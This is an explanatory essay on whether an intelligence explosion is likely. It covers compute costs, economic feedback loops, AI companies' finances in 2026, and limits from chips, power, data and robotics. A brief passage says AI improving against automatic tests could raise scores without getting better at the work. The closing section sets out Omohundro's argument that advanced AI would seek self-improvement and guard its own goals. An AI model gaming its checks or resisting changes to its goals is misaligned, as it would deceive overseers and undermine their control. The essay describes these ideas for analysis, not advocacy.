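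Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. A laboratory could let AI researchers develop improvements on a small budget, then test the best ones in progressively larger runs. If the small tests reliably predicted which methods would work best at full scale, compute would be much less of a bottleneck. But the last step requires a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies can afford.

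## Whether developers could run out of money

If better software can't make up for a fixed stock of chips, developers have to keep buying more. They can get the money from customers, investors or governments. Whether it runs out depends on how much each further step of progress costs and how much money it brings in.

### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, partly because of its cost. According to Noahpinion's summary of their 2026 post, AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam similarly argues that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money.

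Spending figures fit this account. According to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

A rising price per step is to be expected from the way people measure the steps. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes about 17 per cent more effective compute than the last (the 15 per cent given earlier was a difference in logarithms). Ten more points therefore take nearly five times as much, and twenty take about 22 times as much. The price of a point has to rise unless algorithms and chips improve fast enough to offset this. But the rising price stops developers only if the value of a point rises more slowly. A company can afford to pay three times as much for this year's improvement as for last year's if the improvement also earns three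 times as much.

Abilities that models already have, by contrast, get cheaper very quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. According to Hindustan Times, the decline slows from about 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32 per cent after two years. At the initial rate, work that costs $100 when a model can first do it costs $34 three months later.

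As the price of a given level of AI performance falls, a developer with a fixed research budget can run many more AI researchers of last year's quality. But falling prices also hurt developers when they sell AI labour. A company that has spent heavily on a new model may have only a few months to charge a high price before competitors offer the same performance for much less.

### What the economy can afford

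Spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only until it makes up a large share of total output. If it started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 10 per cent of output in just over two years and exceed total output in a little over four. Starting at 0.1 per cent would add only about two years to each of these times.

The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, list it among the best arguments against an acceleration, because productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that, without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.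 A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* also expects compute growth, now about five times a year, to slow within two years, though a slowdown could have causes other than money.

Even if spending grew no faster than the economy, compute would keep growing because chips improve. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more computation each year and the economy grows by 3 per cent, compute grows by a factor of about 1.44 a year, and a tenfold increase takes a little over six years. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At a factor of 4.5 a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months.

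Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that slower growth in compute would delay more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 ECI points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, which gives a rough idea of how much progress could slow.

| Case | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year |
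|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5 times | 3 times | 17 |
| Only training compute slows | 1.44 times | 3 times | 9.5 |
| Research effort slows as well | 1.44 times | 1.44 times | 5 |

If research depends heavily on experiments, the bottom row is the more realistic of the two slowdowns, because a shortage of money would limit experiments as well as training runs. Five years of progress at the recent pace would then take about 18 years.

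This is a good argument that progress can't continue at its present rate with the present sources of funding. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, because the bottom row leaves out any growth in research effort from better AI. It also assumes that the economy grows at its usual rate while AI becomes far more capable, the assumption that believers in an explosion are most likely to reject.

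### How better AI pays for more compute

Good foresaw an economic feedback loop in which a better model brings in revenue or investment, which the developer spends on compute and data for the next model.

Automation makes the loop strong because a richer economy can build more machines to do research, and the extra machines can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A richer economy has no direct way to produce more human researchers, because higher incomes no longer lead to larger populations.

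Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes these loops. It comes from a more general theory that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and the economist Anton Korinek published in April 2026. The condition for software alone, given earlier, used A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for its rate of improvement and C for AI capability. The new condition adds economic output (Y), training compute (T), data (D), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (I). Progress accelerates when three terms add up to more than 1:

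- **Software:** ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)]
- **Money for training:** ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- **Money for research:** ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, I)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)]

The software term restates the old condition, since it exceeds 1 exactly when the feedback from algorithms alone is enough for acceleration. The training term describes a loop in which better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, which raise capability again. This loop doesn't depend on better algorithms, so if it were strong enough, progress could accelerate without new ideas. In the research term, the extra output pays for experiments and AI researchers, who find better algorithms.

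Both money terms contain ε(Y, C), the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If better AI brings in no extra money, this elasticity is zero and only the software term remains.

For a worked example, suppose that a 1 per cent increase in:

- algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and makes further improvements harder to find, so that ε(Ȧ, A) is 0.5
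- training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent
- data raises capability by 0.1 per cent
- capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent and raises output by 0.5 per cent
- compute for research, covering both experiments and AI researchers, speeds up research by 0.4 per cent.

| Term | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Money for training | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.3 |
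| Money for research | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

In this example, progress fades if the stock of chips is fixed, because the software term is only 0.6. The two money terms add 0.5, which raises the total to 1.1, above the threshold. Someone who measured only the software loop would wrongly conclude that there was no danger of an explosion.

The example is just as sensitive in the other direction. If a 1 per cent gain in capability raises output by 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5, the money terms add 0.4 and the total is exactly 1. If it raises output by 0.25 per cent, the total is 0.85 and progress fades. The technology is the same in all three cases, and only the amount customers or investors will pay for better AI differs.

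The condition assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output, so a developer with 1 per cent more money adds 1 per cent more chips. This assumption fails if chip makers are already selling all they can produce. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, which is partly why they did not try to estimate the economic loops.

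### One company's revenue and the world's income

Output in this condition can mean an AI company's revenue or an economy's GDP. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the company level, and think it could accelerate progress even if AI had little effect on the wider economy. Much of their disagreement with people who expect money to run out is about which measure of output matters.

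A rough calculation shows how different the readings are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If better models account for all the growth in revenue, each 1 per cent increase in effective compute raises revenue by about 0.42 per cent (ln 3 ÷ ln 13.5), which is the strength of the training term without data. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and the return to research is 1, the research term is two thirds of 0.42, or 0.28.

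Together, the money terms come to about 0.7. The earlier estimates of the software loop, based on what Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, were about 0.2 if labour is a third of research effort and 0.56 if the reported speed-up is taken at face value. Adding these gives a total between 0.9 and 1.26, a range that includes the threshold. The total is probably too high, since revenue also grows when salespeople find new customers or when existing customers learn to use the product. It is still a reason not to rule out an intelligence explosion just because the software loop is weak.

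If GDP is used in place of revenue, the money terms fall almost to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If AI raised GDP by the same percentage, and effective compute kept growing at the same rate, each 1 per cent increase in effective compute would raise GDP by about 0.001 per cent.

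Executives may well be underestimating AI, but their estimates would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for GDP to respond as strongly as company revenue has. For now, the loop works because AI companies are taking a growing share of everyone else's spending. That can continue for some years, since AI is still a small part of the economy. Once the share stops rising, the loop will depend on how much AI enlarges the economy, and the argument about running out of GDP will apply.

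Revenue also depends on broad capabilities, while the software loop needs only the narrow set that helps with AI research. If only that set improved quickly, the software loop would strengthen while the economic loops stayed weak, and the developer would need outside money for every new chip.

AI companies have some room to earn more from the abilities their models already have. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. But competition makes it hard for companies to capture much of that difference, as Roodman's falling prices suggest.

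### The companies' finances in late 2026

Anthropic's accounts show that the economic loop is working and how much it depends on continued growth. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a twelvefold rise, far above the industry's usual threefold a year.

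But quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Anthropic also went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, for which it mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was small, at about 3 per cent of revenue, and growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. (The company's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that lenders can exchange for shares.)

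The greater risk comes from Anthropic's commitments to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue triples every year, the company would take in that much within about two and a half years. Anthropic can probably afford its commitments if it keeps growing this fast for a few more years, but probably can't if growth stops soon. Much depends on when the payments fall due and which contracts it can renegotiate.

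OpenAI relies more heavily on outside money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company therefore spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to show that growth has stalled, but a long plateau would be serious for a company with such large losses.

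These accounts do not show how much of the money went into making AI more capable rather than serving customers. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Some critics replied that the company's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee. If the critics are right, the acceleration came from rising spending and should end when the spending levels off.

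METR had already ruled out one version of this objection, since it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress supports this. Kaplan also reported that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If so, a funding shortage would harm Anthropic's final training runs less than outsiders would have guessed.

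Neither point fully answers the critics. Anthropic could have spent the money on experiments and on running AI researchers, which is how companies find better algorithms. Kaplan's statement is evidence that progress no longer depends mainly on increasingly expensive training runs, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic could have made the same progress on a smaller budget.

### When investors change their minds

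Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of the money they spend from investors who expect future earnings, rather than from current revenue. They suggest reading Y in the condition as a company's budget, so that ε(Y, C) measures how much extra money better AI brings in through sales and fundraising combined.

Raising money from investors can make the economic loop much faster than sales alone would allow. A company with an impressive new model can raise money in weeks based on what later models might earn, and buy compute long before customers have paid for it. Signs of an intelligence explosion would probably make investors willing to provide even more. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if self-sustaining progress were feasible, the returns to spending on compute and data would be high, so investment would rise.

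Investors could also withdraw while AI keeps improving, because it earns less than they had hoped. The condition's ε(Y, C) would then turn negative for a while, with better models bringing in less money than worse ones had. Funding for AI research has collapsed before, in the AI winters, but in those cases progress itself had disappointed the funders.

Investors rarely provide the whole sum at once, so they have regular chances to reconsider. In early 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to fund growth in steps of about ten times, checking the returns before each new step, than to fund a thousandfold increase at once. A thousandfold increase would then require three separate decisions to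 continue, each involving ten times as much money as the last.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the result of the American midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

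Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money. A company whose shares fell by a quarter would have to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. This matters to Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. But a fall of this size is far less serious than a collapse in funding, and investors who doubt that AI will be profitable may still expect it to become more capable.

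If funding ran out, companies would probably cut research before they cut paid services. Based on its third-quarter figures, OpenAI would have to halve its costs to match its income. Experiments and AI researchers bring in no immediate revenue, so they would be obvious early cuts. A funding crisis could therefore weaken the self-improvement loop by much more than it reduced a company's total spending.

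A developer's bankruptcy would have a smaller effect on the industry as a whole. Its rented chips would go back to their owners, who would look for other customers, and creditors would sell the rest, probably at a discount. Google, which can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, might then get more compute for its money. Governments could also step in if they regarded AI as a matter of national security. Progress would stop everywhere only if investors, profitable technology companies and governments all stopped funding it at about the same time.

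The effect of a sharp fall in funding would also depend on when it happened. If the software loop were still weak, progress would slow for years. If the loop had already passed the threshold, progress would slow at first, but the fall could not by itself stop the acceleration as long as the developer could still pay for electricity and keep its chips.

Restrictions on releasing models can have a similar effect to a loss of investor confidence. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow growth in revenue and in the spending it funds. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use can still run it as a researcher, so the software loop can continue. But the developer gives up the model's revenue and has to persuade investors to fund a model they cannot see customers using.

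## Limits that money cannot quickly lift

Extra revenue speeds up AI progress only if developers can buy more chips with it, and at the end of 2026 the chips are often unavailable. When the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC broke ground on another factory in Arizona on 4 December, several customers asked for more capacity in their speeches. *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*, on the Taiwanese news site udn, reports that the head of the chip designer Broadcom recalled asking TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, for more capacity as a good friend. Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too, and asked what he should do about them.

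Broadcom could have paid, and some sceptics think cases like this are typical. They think time is scarcer than either money or intelligence. A chip factory takes years to build, and a drug trial has to run long enough to show whether patients get better. Paying more or thinking harder can speed these up only to a point.

### Three loops at three speeds

How much this matters depends on which kind of self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips and do everything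 this requires, from mining raw materials to building factories.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | a million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

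Forethought calls these numbers very rough. It estimated the chances assuming that AI already does all the work in the loop and that neither regulation nor war interferes.

Chip production is the slowest loop but also the most likely to accelerate. Unlike software progress, it can grow without new ideas, which get harder to find. If a set of robots and factories can build a copy of itself, two sets can build two copies in the same time, and any improvement in the robots speeds this up. Chip technology lies between software and chip production. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, which is similar to the ratio in Thorstad's example of Moore's law.

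A weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion, but would make a sudden one unlikely. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent if AI runs both the software and chip technology loops, and 90 per cent if it runs all three. But a loop with a three-month delay can repeat 40 times in a decade, while one with a three-year delay can repeat only three times.

The software loop may also have less room for improvement than the table suggests. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match the best humans will take 10^29 operations to train, while a person's learning takes about 10^24, so closing that gap would be a 100,000-fold gain. The rest of the trillion-fold gain comes from a guess that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain. James Tillman doubts one such estimate, which rests on a rule for dividing compute between model size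 and data. According to Forethought's summary of his podcast discussion with Davidson, the estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

The first part of the estimate now also looks doubtful. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If AI matched the best humans after 10^27 operations of training, a gain of only a thousandfold would bring it to human efficiency. Software might then run out of easy gains early, and further progress would have to wait for hardware. Forethought describes a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain and the hardware loops take over, slowly at first.

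In its more rapid scenario, the fast loop runs first, and the AI it produces shortens the delays by finding quicker ways to build factories and adapt them to new chips. That is possible, but in 2026 demand for AI has been lengthening the delays.

### Chips and memory

Wei said in June 2026 that demand had exceeded what TSMC could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, is one of the tightest points. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) cites industry estimates that TSMC can package about 106,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027.

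More than doubling in a year is fast for heavy industry, but the total supply of AI chips has been growing faster, at about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If packaging limited supply and grew 2.14-fold a year, each wafer would have to provide about 54 per cent more computing power than the year before to sustain that growth (3.3 ÷ 2.14).

TSMC faces the same problem with its own suppliers. By July its expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times the original estimate, and some tools now take eight months to arrive instead of three to six. The company usually uses its size to bargain for discounts, but this year, according to the same report, it ordered at the existing prices, apparently because timely delivery mattered more than a discount.

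Memory chips are also in short supply. Micron has already committed much of its 2027 output, according to *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investors' site Money Morning. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ talebi çip arzını aştı* reports that AMD now plans capacity with its suppliers three to five years ahead, up from one or two.

AI companies can still get more of the existing chips by outbidding other buyers. Suppliers are diverting memory from phones and PCs to data centres, according to Money Morning. But if AI companies bought all the available memory, they would have to wait for new factories to get more.

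### Power and permission

Chips need electricity and a building, which a developer can't always buy quickly either. Data centres already use 8 per cent of Texas's power, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), published by an advocacy outlet. Two more doublings would bring their use to about a third of the power Texas uses today. Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections to the grid while the state audits its energy supply. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

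Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that compute for the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stopped it. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years from early 2025. This leaves time for a lot of progress, but the limit is close enough to matter if the software loop is weak.

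Local opposition could bring this limit closer. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion, roughly matching the whole of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Some of these projects were only delayed, so the figure overstates the lost capacity. Legislators in 14 states had also proposed statewide moratoriums.

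In November, voters went further and passed 44 local measures restricting data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). One small town in North Dakota sided with the industry. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that AI companies had spent millions of dollars on Ohio's races over the previous year, so the vote was a fairly direct test of whether money could get them permission to build.

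Most of these votes apply to only one town, so a developer can look for another site. A grid pause covering all of Texas is a much bigger obstacle. But even a national ban on new data centres would leave the existing ones running, so the software loop would continue.

### Experience that nobody has recorded

Some of the data that models would need to learn from may also not exist yet. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* made this case in July 2026, drawing largely on Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Reed's *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) had argued that AI gets good at what it can practise. Reed says programming was a lucky case because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, it has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the job. He compares learning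 from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude, for example, can write persuasively about the board game Dominion but still play it badly.

AI learns from far more examples than people do. Better algorithms may need fewer, but Reed argues that they don't help when there are no relevant examples. He also doubts that a company could simulate the missing experience, because it would have to know what customers, voters or enemy soldiers will do, and nobody can find that out until they do it.

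AI research also requires skills of this kind, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running enormous computing clusters. Reed expects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated the job, an AI company would need months of recordings to begin, and its first attempt would fail. Reed also expects that enough such obstacles would make an intelligence explosion take several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that his work depends on scarce experts, and that few top specialists are available for exercises on resisting malicious instructions.

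Davidson, who had defended the faster view in the Transformer article, replied in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero produced systems that mastered both. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though human learning evolved on the savannah. If AI researchers in a data centre found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, it would probably work for real jobs too. A thousand people in each job could then record themselves working for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience.

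Before that point, Davidson sees two obstacles. Developers now improve their data mostly by getting more out of human experts, and this stops working once AI is better than the experts. AI will also invent techniques that no human has written about, and today's models understand a technique well only after reading a lot about it. Davidson expects these obstacles to slow the explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

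He also argues that they would not stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the last.

The argument depends heavily on the proportion staying the same. If the penalty instead compounds because each generation of AI is further from anything people have written down, steps might take 1.5 times as long, then 2.25, then about 3.4. The same steps would then take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow. Davidson argues that the penalty is constant because every new technique arrives without a large body of human writing about it. That seems plausible for new techniques but is less obvious for data quality, since checking work may get harder the further it goes beyond what anyone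 has done before.

A newly hired manager also has no data on the firm's future customers and learns on the job. Reed's argument about missing data therefore shows that a machine would need time to learn in the real world, but not that it would need as much time as a person, or years rather than months. Davidson guesses that after a software explosion, AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year if companies agreed to share their data. Many refuse today because their data give them an advantage over rivals. He thinks contracts that keep the resulting AI exclusive to one company could overcome this objection.

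The two come closest to agreeing about the period before any explosion. Davidson accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Fast where checking is cheap

The data dispute is partly about which abilities would improve explosively. A model can practise mathematics or code optimisation millions of times a day because a computer can check each attempt, but it can't practise running a company that way. The software loop mostly needs abilities that a computer can check, so progress in these narrow abilities could accelerate even if progress in broader ones did not.

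Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for broad ability to accelerate as well. With C₁ for narrow capability, it is:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + s > 1

The first two terms are the strength of the software loop, as before. The new term, s, is the percentage change in the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If better algorithms help less and less with broad tasks, s is negative.

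Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so that algorithmic progress accelerates, and s is −0.3, which brings the total to 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, people inside the laboratory would see it growing about 58 per cent faster than at the start (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), while their customers would see broad capability growing about 21 per cent more slowly (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

Something like this unevenness is already visible. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, but compares Claude running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand. Few kinds of work are easier to check than proofs. Programming is harder to check, and Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected almost half the AI-written changes that passed an automatic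 test. An AI that improved itself against such tests could keep raising its scores without getting much better at the work.

When an idea has to be tested by a slow experiment, more intelligence can shorten only the time spent thinking. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. A machine that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. The machine could also propose a thousand drugs, and a rich company could test many of them at once. That would produce more drugs, but the first would still take eight years.

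*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that fields such as drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but still expects a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. The paper points out that overall progress is an average across fields and doesn't have to wait for the slowest. Researchers with abundant AI labour could also reuse old data, simulate what they can, and plan each remaining experiment very carefully.

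*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simple model in which a century of technological progress in a decade takes roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. It raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its cautious forecast is that AI research effort will grow ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total, which is far more than the model requires. But the allowance assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If the two are strong complements, as labour and compute may be in AI research, a shortage of experiments will limit progress however much thinking is added. This is probably true of some fields and not others, so the average rate of progress could rise a great deal while medicine, for example, sped up much less.

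Narrow progress could still do harm even if broad progress were slow. Davidson lists computer security among the skills that developers would train hard during a software explosion, because it carries over to AI research. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

### Factories that build factories

If AI eventually did all physical work as well, it could make the chips, power stations and laboratories it was short of. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial growth. Today, extra machines have limited use without extra workers to run them, but robots that could build both machines and more robots would remove that limit.

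Binder estimated how fast such an economy could grow, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which a self-reproducing economy could expand. The data came from 2017 American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. With robots in place of workers, the calculation gives a doubling of physical output about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. This assumes that there is no new technology and that the economy puts its output back into growth. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months.

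Robot labour would be cheap on these assumptions. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks.

Getting started takes longer, because few of the robots and the machines that make them exist yet. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for total output and about four years for electricity generation. Denain and Rivière (2026) studied this early period for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assuming that people still ran the factories. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even with unlimited money, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's speed into force at a joint. Even if every reducer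 went into a humanoid, current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At a steady ten million a year, building a billion humanoids would take a century. If robots helped to build robots and output doubled every year from that level, it would take less than seven years.

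Energy and materials would slow it more than stop it. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels could run on solar, batteries and nuclear power, but its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a tenfold rise in its costs would raise overall costs by about 9 per cent. An average like this can hide a shortage of one mineral or part that has no good substitute, as with the reducers. Such shortages usually last until somebody builds another factory or finds another design, which could still take years.

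Forethought estimates that the energy that can be captured on Earth would limit chip production to about 100,000 times today's level. Reaching that limit would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one a year. Forethought thinks doubling times could in theory eventually fall to days, because fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number that fast. Flies are weak evidence about chip factories, as Forethought partly concedes. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and machines that can may take longer to make.

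Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do all the work that the growing industries need, so it can't show that developers will build such AI. But it counts against the claim that physical limits would permanently keep machines near their present scale. On his figures, those limits would delay the expansion by years, perhaps a decade.

People could delay it for longer by refusing to allow it. Binder thinks a lasting refusal is unlikely, because any state or country that allowed it would become vastly richer than its neighbours. That argument is good for robots and ordinary factories, which many countries could build, but weaker for advanced chips. The chip supply chain runs through a few companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a country that lost access to it would need years to build its own.

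## Why a machine might pursue its own goals and want resources

The fifth step of the intelligence explosion argument is that the machine would pursue goals of its own. This needs a separate argument, because the first four steps concern only how capable machines become. If people directed the factories that build more factories, the result would be a very rich human economy with very capable tools.

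### Goals and intelligence

In this argument, a system has a goal if it selects actions that bring some result closer and changes course when something gets in the way. It does not need to feel pleasure or pain. Some people object that machines cannot be motivated without these feelings, but Good pointed out in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, which is all this argument requires. He added that machines might turn out to have feelings after all.

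But people choose the missile's target. To have goals of its own, a machine would need a *final goal* that its developers did not intend, and it would have to keep pursuing that goal when its instructions changed or its task ended. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake. Most of what an agent does serves *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help it achieve something else.

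Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This follows quite directly from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end, so a superb planner could have the final goal of curing diseases or of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

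The thesis is a reply to people who expect machines to become kind as they become clever. Bostrom argues that it would hold even if there were moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan extremely well without fully understanding those truths. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They think that a machine could threaten humanity only if its intelligence included reflecting on its own goals, and that such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without this kind of reflection, which seems a sufficient answer.

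Orthogonality gives just as little support to the view that clever machines will turn against people. A machine whose only goal is to answer its owner's questions is as possible as one whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Bostrom says that if designers can reliably give a machine a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The fifth step therefore depends on how developers make their machines and how well they control the result.

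### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even harmless goals would lead to dangerous behaviour. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He did not derive goals from intelligence. As Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains, he calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. So every system he discusses has a goal by definition. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

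1. Some of the system's possible actions change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, so it has reason to work out exactly what the goal is.
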